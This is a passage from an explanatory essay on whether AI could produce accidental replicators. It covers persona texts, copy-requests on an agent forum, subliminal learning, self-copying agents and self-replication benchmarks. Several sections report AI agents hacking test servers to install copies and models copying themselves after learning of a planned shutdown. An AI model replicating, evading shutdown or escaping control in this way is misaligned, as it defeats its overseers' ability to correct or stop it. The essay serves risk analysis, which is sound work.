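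About 91 per cent of the material appeared in top-level posts, as if someone were broadcasting it. If agents had been infecting one another, we would expect the themes to travel down chains of replies. Li also estimated how quickly the features of an opening post disappear as agents reply to each other. The half-life was 0.58 replies in threads people had seeded and 0.72 in autonomous ones, so only about 30 and 38 per cent of the original character, respectively, was left after one reply. This doesn't rule out spread altogether, because agents can also copy a theme into new posts of their own.

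A count of identical or similar posts is weak evidence that something spread between agents, partly because a few accounts can write many of the posts. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments in the first part of Li's data, almost all of them on one day. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, or more than one every four minutes. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) treats posts as a "cascade" if at least two agents use the same run of two to five words. By that rule, two agents that took "my human" from the instruction file would count as a cascade even if neither had copied the other.

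*Mind Viruses* (2026) looked directly for posts containing requests to be copied. The researchers took 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign for a token, which halved the number. They then searched for phrases such as "repost this", which left about 35,000 posts, and had a language model judge each one. The model identified roughly 2,000 posts by 400 authors as requests to be copied, or one in 350 of the posts left after the spam was removed. The most prominent advertised m/askmoltys, a section of the forum, and included instructions for agents to keep a block of text in their own posts so that it would spread further.

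In every cluster examined, one agent or a handful had written nearly everything, and spontaneous reposts by others were a small share. By the formula for imported disease, a small share of reposts means a small R. If a tenth of the copies were spontaneous, R would be about 0.1, and the message would stop spreading soon after its author stopped posting it. This is the clearest measurement in any of the cases, and it is reassuring, at least about crude requests to be copied.

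The search provides less evidence about accidental replicators, because it began with words that people use when they want something to spread. A useful tip that agents kept repeating would contain no such words, so the filter would have dropped it at the first step. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that information seldom left the platform and that agents largely ignored soft guidance, though instructions they had to obey changed their behaviour overnight. These findings suggest that Moltbook's agents were unlikely to adopt and pass on suggestions of any kind. Agents with real jobs and a shared memory might do so more readily.

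### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these texts carry their content in the open, so a search for the right words can find them. A language model can also acquire a trait from another model through data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the design, which has four steps:

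1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They have it do something unrelated, such as continuing sequences of numbers.
3. They train a second model, the student, on these sequences.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Before the third step, the researchers delete any answer that contains anything but numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it still names cats more often than it did before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have used this method to transfer backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger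 sets off.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the models' common starting point. The core of the argument is short. Let θ stand for the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and suppose that teacher and student both start from θ. Getting the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Write J for the matrix that tells how the outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by about ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

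Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's overall change, and usually moves it closer. The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because Δ then doesn't describe the difference between student and teacher. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points.

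Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found that the limit is less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted how many students chose the teacher's animal more often than every control student did. The control students had learned from the numbers of a teacher without the trait.

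| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the 14 per cent is far above chance, so a trait can pass between model families. But the effect is weak when the models don't share a base model, and the models are far smaller than commercial ones.

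The channel may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, up from 9 per cent, when tested with the system prompt used in training (the standing instructions at the top of a chat). With no system prompt, the figure was 13 per cent. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of only a small add-on (the method known as LoRA). Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal.

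Subliminal learning copies traits imperfectly, and evolution could act on the resulting variation. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. But the experiments don't meet the last of Lewontin's conditions, that a trait affects how much it gets copied. A teacher's preference for wolves, for example, doesn't lead anyone to train more models on the numbers it generates. Flattery might meet this condition. If users rate flattering answers highly, and a company trains its next model on highly rated answers, flattery would help supply its own training data.

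This matters for the Spiral Personas because Lopez recommended that AI companies remove texts about spirals from training data. That would stop new models from learning the style from those texts. But if a company trains a model on the outputs of an older one with the same base, the new model might still acquire the tendency, even if the company deletes every mention of spirals. No one has shown this happening with any trait outside an experiment.

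### Which cases count

| Case | What spread | Hosts | Did changes carry over? | R above 1? | Did anyone want it to spread? | Time before someone described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral Personas | Manifestos, seeds, spores | Users and their chatbots | Yes, but the effect on spread is unknown | Unknown, perhaps in spring 2025 | Many users, not OpenAI | About 5 months |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | A phrase | Authors and language models | Barely | Unknown | No | About 5 years |
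| Ayrey's mock religion | Jokes, scripture, a token's name | Ayrey, his bot, traders | Yes | Probably, for some weeks in 2024 | Yes | None |
| Crustafarianism on Moltbook | A theme for posts | Agents and their operators | Unclear | No sign of it after the first days | Probably | Days |
| The m/askmoltys post | An advertisement with text to copy | Mostly one or a few agents | Unclear | No, well below 1 | Yes | Up to 7 months |

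The early persona texts are the only good candidates for accidental replicators. An AI system wrote them without its makers asking for anything of the kind, and their wording led people to post them and to start new chats with them. They remain candidates even if R never exceeded 1, because a replicator that is dying out is still a replicator. Users and chatbots wrote the seeds to spread the personas, much as a programmer writes a virus, so the seeds are replicators but not accidental ones. It is quite possible that most of the 115 recorded cases arose spontaneously and that copying played only a minor part.

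"Vegetative electron microscopy" was clearly an accident, but it barely qualifies as an active replicator, and the original mistakes came from scanning and translation. Ayrey's religion and the m/askmoltys post are replicators that people deliberately promoted, and Crustafarianism was probably another. Subliminal learning is a way a replicator might spread, but it is not itself a replicator.

So far, this record gives some support to Shah's expectation that good replicators rarely arise by luck. The only R anyone can estimate with much confidence is far below 1, and people were behind most of what spread. But the persona texts are some evidence against Boudry's picture of fully domesticated AI, because OpenAI controlled every copy of GPT-4o and could switch the model off, yet it didn't control what users did with the texts.

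## Whether a software replicator could keep going and do harm

A text or program that gets copied a few times may still disappear within a week. To keep going, a software replicator needs somewhere to run or be read, someone or something to pay for this, copying that preserves whatever makes it spread, and a way to survive deletion. When agents pass a file between projects, its hosts provide and pay for the place where it is run or read, but an AI agent that sets up copies of itself has to find servers and pay for them.

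All these needs affect R. Suppose a copy produces a new one every ten days on average, and lasts twelve days before someone deletes it or the money runs out. R is then 12/10 = 1.2. If people start deleting copies after five days on average, R falls to 0.5 and the replicator dies out. So people can stop a replicator by deleting copies faster than it makes new ones, even if they don't reach every copy at once.

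### Dying out by chance

Even with an R above 1, a new replicator can die out, because it starts with only one or a few copies, and by chance none of them may copy themselves. The simplest model assumes that the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent chance events. With an R of 1.1, each copy then has a 33 per cent chance (e^(−1.1)) of making no copies.

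Let s be the probability that a line starting from a single copy establishes itself. Each new copy starts a line of its own, which also succeeds with probability s. The number of successful lines the first copy starts therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean Rs. The original line fails only if that number is zero, which has probability e^(−Rs), so

s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

The value of s is about 18 per cent when R is 1.1, 58 per cent when R is 1.5 and 80 per cent when R is 2. If R is 1 or less, the only solution is s = 0.

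Most accidental replicators with an R barely above 1 would therefore disappear before anyone had a reason to look for them. But a model that makes one will probably make others like it. If ten start independently with an R of 1.1, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one line lasts.

The Poisson model overestimates the chance of survival if a few copies produce most of the new ones. Suppose one copy in a hundred produces 200 others and the rest produce none. R is still 2, but a line started by one copy has less than a 1 per cent chance of establishing itself. Online sharing tends to be uneven like this, which is a reason to expect many failures for each success.

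### Copying errors

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that errors limit how long a message selection can maintain. If each symbol has a small chance u of being miscopied, the probability that all L symbols come through intact is about e^(−uL). Suppose the original gets copied σ times as often as its altered versions. It can hold its own against them only if σe^(−uL) is greater than 1, or

L < ln σ / u

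If copying makes one error per thousand symbols and the original spreads twice as well as its variants, the original can persist only if it is shorter than about 690 symbols. Beyond this error threshold, copying may continue for a while, but the altered versions crowd out the original and whatever made it spread is lost.

The threshold matters when people or language models rewrite what they pass on, but not when a computer duplicates a file, because u is then practically zero. A reworded instruction can still work, so only errors that change its meaning count. One line telling agents to keep a file is easier to preserve than five pages describing a persona. Li estimated that only 30 to 38 per cent of the character of an opening post on Moltbook survived a single reply. If a message had that chance of being copied intact, the original would have to spread about three times as well as its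 variants to persist.

Some complicated texts may do much better. In April 2026, *persona self replication experiment* described a test with one of the "awakened" personas that users had posted online. The researchers first trained GPT-4o to support the persona, then had the persona direct its own replication onto an ordinary GPT-4o and onto Llama-3.3-70B, a model from another company. The original had difficulty telling the copies from itself. This is evidence that a persona can be copied faithfully between different models, although the persona may be a poor judge of how closely a copy resembles it, and the researchers arranged the copying.

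### Agents made of a few text files

*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, March 2026) describes agents that could copy themselves without copying a model. An OpenClaw agent's character, instructions and memory sit in a few text files of about 50 KB. The program that runs the agent is free to download, and the language model it calls runs on a company's servers. To replicate, the agent only has to copy its files to another server and start the program there.

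A model's weights are far larger than an agent's notes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up 1 TB, a million times the size of even 1 MB of notes. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the notes would take about a second to upload and the weights more than nine days.

But the agent depends on others for almost everything else. Some hosting is free, and an owner may have left the agent a means of payment, but eventually it has to earn money. People have tried having agents bet on prediction markets, do odd jobs, launch cryptocurrency tokens and apply for work. eggsyntax reports that many of these attempts fail and some succeed, though it is hard to tell success from hype. Agents can undercut human workers because they cost so little to run, and people might also support them out of greed or ideology.

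To multiply on its earnings, an agent must make enough profit to pay for copies. Suppose an agent earns $12 a day, spends $10 on hosting and model requests, and needs $40 to start a copy. It can afford a new copy every 20 days, so it must survive for more than 20 days on average to have an R above 1. If its income falls to $9 a day, it cannot pay for any copies once its savings are gone. As copies with the same skills multiply, they will also compete for the same jobs.

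One commenter expected such agents to have many cheap offspring. In his example, a parent could give one copy enough cryptocurrency for 500 million tokens of model use (a token is roughly a short word), or give a hundred copies enough for five million each. If a scammer emptied one wallet, the other 99 copies could carry on. He gave even odds that replicators of this kind would appear by the end of 2026.

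Anyone trying to stop such agents could approach the hosting companies, the firms that provide the models, or the services that move the money, or look for flaws in the agents' software. eggsyntax thinks stopping them could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. An agent on an ordinary server that uses a leading commercial model is easy to cut off once someone has found it, but one that runs an openly available model on a network nobody controls is not. The first agents would probably be the kind that is easier to stop, because only the most capable models could keep an agent going for long. Partly for this reason, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 per cent, not counting scams started by people.

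A reader who ran an OpenClaw agent was more sceptical about the near future, because the models it needed were expensive and the agent rarely did anything without asking permission. He expected this to change in six to nine months, once open models matched the frontier models of early 2026.

Others thought that early replicators might do some good. Bumbling agents would take the easiest money, leaving less for a more capable successor, and would give people practice in dealing with replicators. Another commenter hoped for enough visible trouble to alarm the public, and suggested it was important not to have good defences at first. Someone objected that such trouble would be less convincing as a warning if people had chosen not to prevent it. One commenter predicted that jokes about the agents' stupid mistakes would help people dismiss the danger.

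It is more reasonable to hope for a warning from agents than from accidental replicators. An agent that runs scams and pays for its own servers is at least doing something objectionable. If a useful file causes an accident, people may blame the projects that contain it rather than the file itself.

### Tests of deliberate self-replication

Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can copy themselves together with a model. A team at Fudan University reported an early success in December 2024. According to *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B made a live, separate copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and one built on Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90 per cent.

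The team then extended its tests to 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), telling each one to replicate without explaining how. Each system had to move its files to another simulated machine that it could already access, install what was missing and start a working copy. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. A rate of 10 per cent is only one success in ten trials, so the low figures are very uncertain, but one success is enough to show that replication is possible.

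The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) RepliBench suite breaks self-replication into parts, testing whether a model can obtain resources, get hold of weights, install them on a computer and keep running. In the original 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but the score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An agent that succeeds on 7 per cent of attempts would score 52 per cent.

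*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's finding that measured capability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvements appear only in controlled, simplified environments. Success rates on separate steps also overstate how often an agent would complete the whole process. If replication takes four steps and an agent has an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each, it completes all four about 13 per cent of the time.

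Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, then install a working model and agent there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, compared with 2 of 36 for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore measure skill at installing a replicator more than self-replication.

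Refusals make a large difference to the success rate. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 runs and succeeded in 19 per cent of the rest, which is 7 per cent of all runs.

Some of the copies then copied themselves. Starting from saved copies, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at a second server and 6 per cent at a third, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

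None of these percentages is a value of R, which also depends on how many targets each copy finds. At 6 per cent per attempt, a copy would have to try at least 17 suitable servers to produce more than one new copy on average. The experiments supplied each target, and Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with powerful enough graphics processors is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

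The targets also had no intrusion detection or other layers of defence. Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. But the traffic is less likely to be noticed where nobody is watching the network, and smaller models need less of it.

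Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied such a case in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test that left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

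Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think the copies would be hard to shut down, but their number might take days to double. With a doubling time of three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month if enough devices were available.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Result | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
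| Fudan team, 2024 | Make a live, separate copy of itself | 50% and 90% of trials for two models | Controlled laboratory setting |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Copy itself to another machine | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once | Instruction to replicate, access to the target |
| AISI, 2023 to 2025 | Do separate parts of the task | Rise from 5% to 60% | Simplified environments, parts scored separately |
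| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Break into a server and install a copy | 0% to 81%, depending on the model | Known targets, planted weaknesses, no defences |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Spread to cheap devices | GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence | Some security steps removed |

Most of these tests end once a copy is running, but the copy then has to keep running. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered this in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It uses the term "rogue replication" for an AI system's ability to acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and to evade shutdown. METR thought it very unlikely that models developed over the following six months would be able to do this.

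The reasoning rested partly on a forecast. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted as the time a human would need. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this was about 2 hours 40 minutes, and a deliberately aggressive projection put that figure at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Even then, agents would fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert 20 hours. The forecast ran only to April 2026, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

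METR's other reason, which has held up better, is that a rogue agent would face fraud investigators and police who adapt to what it does, while a benchmark task stays the same. METR also found that agents do worse in messy real situations than their benchmark scores suggest. Some could solve programming problems that take people an hour but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. Reliability matters because an agent that has to get ten things right to stay in business, with an 80 per cent chance at each, succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

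Past computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, didn't need such general competence. Rohlf (2024) notes in *AI Replication* that early worms could reach more than a tenth of the internet's computers within hours. Worms became rarer because software got harder to attack, owners installed fixes sooner, computers became less alike, and attackers came to prefer stealth. A preference for stealth wouldn't restrain an accidental replicator, and a worm that contains a language model could cope better with unfamiliar machines. Rohlf's judgement that no existing model could break into real systems is out of date, but he is still right that replicators need processors, storage and money.

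### From instructed tests to accidents

In nearly all these tests, people told the AI system to copy itself or gave it a task that required copying. The results therefore show what someone could do with such a system on purpose, not how often a system with an ordinary task would start a line of copies. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, even as the measured ability rose.

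In some experiments, models copied themselves without being directly asked to. Pan and colleagues describe a system that was working on an unrelated task, learned that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself elsewhere. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which Air and colleagues cite, found that more than half of the models it tested attempted self-replication under operational pressure. The researchers had designed these situations to bring out the behaviour, so it could be much rarer in ordinary use. These replicators also wouldn't count as accidental, because the systems tried to copy themselves as a means to something else.

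The tests are just as uninformative about replicators that rely on hosts to copy them, because an AI system could fail every test and still write a file that spreads. The persona texts of 2025 spread to some extent even though GPT-4o never copied its weights anywhere. Measuring how often agents keep and pass on what they read would be more useful for replicators like these.

The tests do bear on how far an accident could go once it started. If ordinary agents can install software, rent servers and set up other agents, a text that gets them to do so has more capable hosts than a chain letter does.

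### Three kinds of harm

The most predictable harm is the use of resources. If agents read a 1,000-token file in 100 million jobs a day, they would use 100 billion tokens a day. eggsyntax estimates that model providers handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, so the file would account for less than 1 per cent. People might not mind that, but a file whose share doubled every five days could go from 1 per cent to 64 per cent in a month if it found enough hosts. Long before then, higher bills and slower jobs would give people a reason to look for the cause. This harm is fairly easy to undo, because it ends when people delete the file.

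What the copies do can matter more than how many there are. For example, one version of the working notes might advise agents to skip a slow security check. Jobs would finish sooner, so programmers would keep that version, and eventually 20,000 projects would have the same weakness. The file would use almost no resources, and nobody would complain until an attacker found the weakness. Deleting the file then wouldn't repair the projects. From replicating agents, eggsyntax expects mainly scams, phishing and spam, and compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which are costly but don't threaten civilisation.

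Evolution towards resistance does harm indirectly, by making the other harms last longer and take more effort to stop. One commenter on eggsyntax's post argued, citing antibiotics, that people shouldn't intervene against replicators unless they are reasonably sure of removing all of them in a given niche. That seems too strict. As eggsyntax replied, resistance might be less of a concern while there are few replicators and not much mutation. Even if the copies vary, deleting most of a harmful population reduces the damage in the meantime.

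But the commenter is right that a nearly complete clean-up can fail. Suppose ten copies survive and people then relax, so that R returns to its old value. By the same formula, the chance that all ten lines die out is 14 per cent if R is 1.1 and about one in eight million if R is 2.

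## Whether AI could produce physical replicators by accident

The oldest form of this worry concerns machines built molecule by molecule. In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that tough artificial "bacteria" might out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process. People came to call this scenario grey goo, and Krueger's replicator that doubles every minute is a version of it.

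Drexler later argued against this picture. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered public debate about nanotechnology, and summarised "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix. They mainly argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines, because systems without them are simpler and more efficient. A fixed factory could take in prepared chemicals and follow outside instructions to make the parts for a second factory on command. Production could still grow exponentially, but the factory couldn't move about, live off natural materials or gradually mutate.

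A runaway replicator would need abilities that the factory lacks, packed into a tiny machine along with its own instructions. Phoenix and Drexler thought that building one would be very difficult and bring little benefit. On this view, a fault is extremely unlikely to turn a factory into a runaway replicator. They favoured a ban on anything like it, and the Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology also ruled out such machines.

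### Speed and heat

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) similarly wrote that machines able to consume every kind of living matter "are highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". But he also calculated what would happen if they existed.

Physical replicators couldn't consume the whole planet, because ordinary rock contains far too little usable energy. Living matter supplies both carbon and energy, and there are about 5 × 10^15 kg of it, roughly a billionth of the Earth's mass. Freitas estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would have 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. Starting from one replicator, it would take about 110 doublings to use up the carbon in the biosphere, or about three hours at that speed.

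A shortage of sulphur and the time needed to travel would slow it down. Existing designs for such machines use much more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for enough of it could make each round of copying up to 41 times longer, which would turn the three hours into five days. Freitas calculated that machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the globe, and that to cover it in six hours, someone would have to release them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. The month is the more relevant figure because an accident would normally start in one place.

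The tightest limit is heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would waste about 100 MJ, so the last round of copying would release about 5 × 10^23 J. If the Earth's average surface temperature is not to rise above T, that round must take at least

t = E / (aT⁴ − S)

where E is the heat released, S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs (1.75 × 10^17 W), and aT⁴ is the heat the Earth radiates into space, with T in kelvins and a equal to about 2.8 × 10^7. Without the machines, T is 281 K in this simplified model. If they warm the surface by 4°C, t is about 20 months. At 19°C of warming it is about four months, and at the boiling point of water about two weeks.

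Their heat would therefore reveal fast replicators. Slow ones could produce too little heat to notice, so people would have to find them by sampling soil, water and air. But slow replicators would need many years, and plants would grow back in the meantime. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

He concluded that every case he examined allowed early detection, but one of his examples leaves very little time. Machines that floated in the air and ran on sunlight could double in under an hour. They would go from blocking 1 per cent of the sunlight, which instruments could detect, to blocking nearly all of it in three and a half hours. Better dust monitors might find them sooner. In a reply to the paper, Peter McCluskey objected that killing living things may require much less energy than turning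 them into machines, so destruction could spread about ten times faster than the heat limit suggests. McCluskey also doubted that detection was the hardest part, since people knew about AIDS and wildfires and still struggled to stop them.

Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from a replicator much simpler than grey goo, one that lives on a single uniform, energy-rich material such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. Vehicles would carry it from road to road. Such a replicator is also more plausible as an accident, because designing a machine that uses only one material means solving fewer problems.

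### What a search could find

The engineering argument relies on people designing the machines and having no reason to add what a runaway replicator needs. An AI search might combine features that no engineer would think to combine. Freitas himself suggested this could happen in deliberate experiments to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly copy and alter the designs that score best.

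But the available materials limit what a search can find. Suppose a replicator needs ten features, and a design produced for some other purpose has each of them with an independent probability of one in a hundred. The chance that it has all ten is 10^−20, and even among a billion designs, the chance of a replicator is only about one in a hundred billion. If the material already supplies eight of the ten features, the chance per design is one in 10,000, and an AI system could easily make that many designs.

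The features may not be independent, either. If a company wants a mining robot for remote places, its search might reward designs that work unattended, repair damage and use local materials. These abilities would also help a replicator. This weakens the argument that nobody has a reason to build them, although the robot would still need to make motors and computer chips to copy itself.

Whether AI could produce physical replicators by accident depends most on the material. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) point out in *Embodied artificial evolution* that bacteria already reproduce, whereas nobody has worked out how to make machines built from motors, gears and microelectronics do so. Phoenix and Drexler's argument is strong for machines made from scratch, but it offers little reassurance about designs made from living cells.

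### Frog cells that gather other cells

The best-known example uses xenobots, small moving clusters of frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took stem cells from early frog embryos. When about 3,000 of these cells are left together, they form a sphere and grow tiny hairs that let the sphere swim. The researchers put 12 spheres in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. The swimming spheres pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming spheres over five days. No offspring formed in dishes without spheres.

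The researchers then moved the offspring to a new dish with more loose cells. Replication stopped after one generation in four of five trials and after two in the fifth. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to swim.

The AI's task was to find a shape for the first generation that would keep the process going longer. It worked in simulation:

1. The program generated 16 random shapes.
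2. It put nine copies of each shape in a simulated dish with loose cells.
3. It scored each shape by the number of generations that followed, with part marks for coming close to another.
4. It copied and altered the shapes, kept the better ones and repeated the process.

The best shape that the researchers could build was a C with a narrow mouth. They cut clusters into this shape by hand, and three trials produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection ended the two-generation trial early. The samples are very small, but the chain was two and a half times as long on average.

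The search was therefore designed to find replication, so a longer chain was not an accident. The C shape it produced was still unexpected. *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021) quotes Kriegman as saying that the shape is "not something a human engineer would come up with".

The more important surprise was that the ordinary spheres began replicating within days, before the search and without any selection for replication. In earlier experiments, both ordinary spheres and clusters designed by AI had swept synthetic particles into piles as a side effect of moving. This side effect became reproduction only when the researchers replaced the particles with living cells, so testing the clusters among plastic beads would not have revealed it.

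Reading the design wouldn't have helped much either, because a xenobot has no copying routine for an inspector to find. In the classical theory, a self-replicating machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint. Kriegman and colleagues could find no separate parts of a xenobot that correspond to these. *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) likewise attributes xenobot behaviour to biological development rather than a designed control system.

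The clusters were still far from causing an outbreak. People supplied the loose cells, chose the largest offspring and moved them to new dishes. Each round took a week. The C-shaped clusters produced spheres, so the improvement in shape couldn't build up from one generation to the next. Brown reports that the team considers xenobots safe because they are confined to a laboratory, easy to destroy and subject to review by ethics experts.

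Surviving outside the lab may be easier than it sounds. *Biological Robots* (2023) notes that xenobots can live in fresh water without food, whereas clusters of mammalian cells would need special nutrients and controlled carbon dioxide. But a xenobot that escaped into a pond would die without offspring after a week or two, because ponds don't contain thousands of loose frog stem cells. Researchers have since made moving clusters from adult human cells, according to *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, so such movement isn't limited to cells from frog embryos. Moving clusters become replicators, though, only if they meet suitable building material.

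### Genomes written by AI

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that use bacteria as hosts, and that some of the genomes worked.

The researchers made these phages deliberately. They chose viruses that infect only bacteria and built the designs to see whether they would multiply. The result therefore isn't evidence of how often a model would write a working genome while doing something else. It does show that an AI system can now design a physical replicator without solving most of the problems that Phoenix and Drexler described, because phages multiply using machinery that bacteria already have. A sequence on a computer still can't infect anything until someone decides to make it, which gives people a chance to stop.

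### Robots that evolve

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robot Evolution* that if robots could reproduce and evolve, they wouldn't need human-level intelligence to do significant harm. Animal-level intelligence could be enough, because robots have bodies and can act in large numbers. The paper compares the danger to a plague of locusts, in which a single insect does little harm but the swarm can cause a famine.

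They also expect that selecting robots for ordinary tasks could have side effects. Robots that people breed to collect building materials might take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. This resembles Krueger's worry about by-products, except that everyone would know the robots could reproduce but would be surprised by what they did, as with the cane toads in Australia.

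The comparison with locusts supports the claim about intelligence but not the claim about numbers. Locusts can make more locusts from grass, but a robot needs processors, batteries and sensors. In 2021 no 3D printer could make a complete working robot. In the projects that Eiben and colleagues describe, robot arms assemble printed parts and ready-made components. If the supply of chips stops, the robots can't reproduce, however well they have adapted.

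Their main proposal for control is keeping reproduction in a few central facilities, where people can count, test and limit new robots. They think it very unlikely, though conceivable, that robots would find another way to reproduce. A more ordinary weakness is that people grow fond of robots. If a lovable robot persuades its owner to let it have offspring, lovableness will spread, whether or not the robot is useful.

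### From a result to a release

As of October 2026, there seems to be no public account of an AI system running an open-ended search on materials that can replicate. Many automated laboratories work with ones that can't. For example, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders. Others handle living cells. By 2009, a robot called Adam was planning and running its own experiments on yeast, but it was testing hypotheses about yeast genes, not running an open-ended search, and yeast already replicates without a robot's help. Companies don't have to publish what their laboratories do, so the lack of a public account is only moderate evidence that no such search is happening.

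For an accident to become an outbreak, someone or something has to build the design, the result has to leave the laboratory, and it has to find enough hosts or building material outside to keep R above 1. Automation mainly makes the first condition easier to meet, because nobody looks at each design before it is built if a machine builds and tests thousands overnight. The difficulty of meeting the third condition depends on the material and hardly at all on the AI. It is very hard to meet for xenobots and for robots that need chips, but easier for anything that can use a common living host, so containment is much more important for replicators of that kind.

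None of these barriers applies to objects that people copy willingly, because such objects don't need to move, feed or copy themselves. Eiben and colleagues imagined in 2012 that home fabricators might one day form a network in which billions of users choose, alter and pass on designs. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale with today's 3D printers. For example, an AI system could design a shelf bracket and people could share the file. Someone's thinner version might then spread fastest because it prints in half the time. If the thinner bracket cracks after a year, thousands of homes would have the same fault.

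## Whether anyone would notice in time

If an AI-designed shelf bracket cracked in thousands of homes, each owner would see one broken bracket, and most would blame the plastic. To find out that a replicator exists, people have to get through four steps:

1. Something keeps a trace of it, such as a log entry, a saved file or a blood sample.
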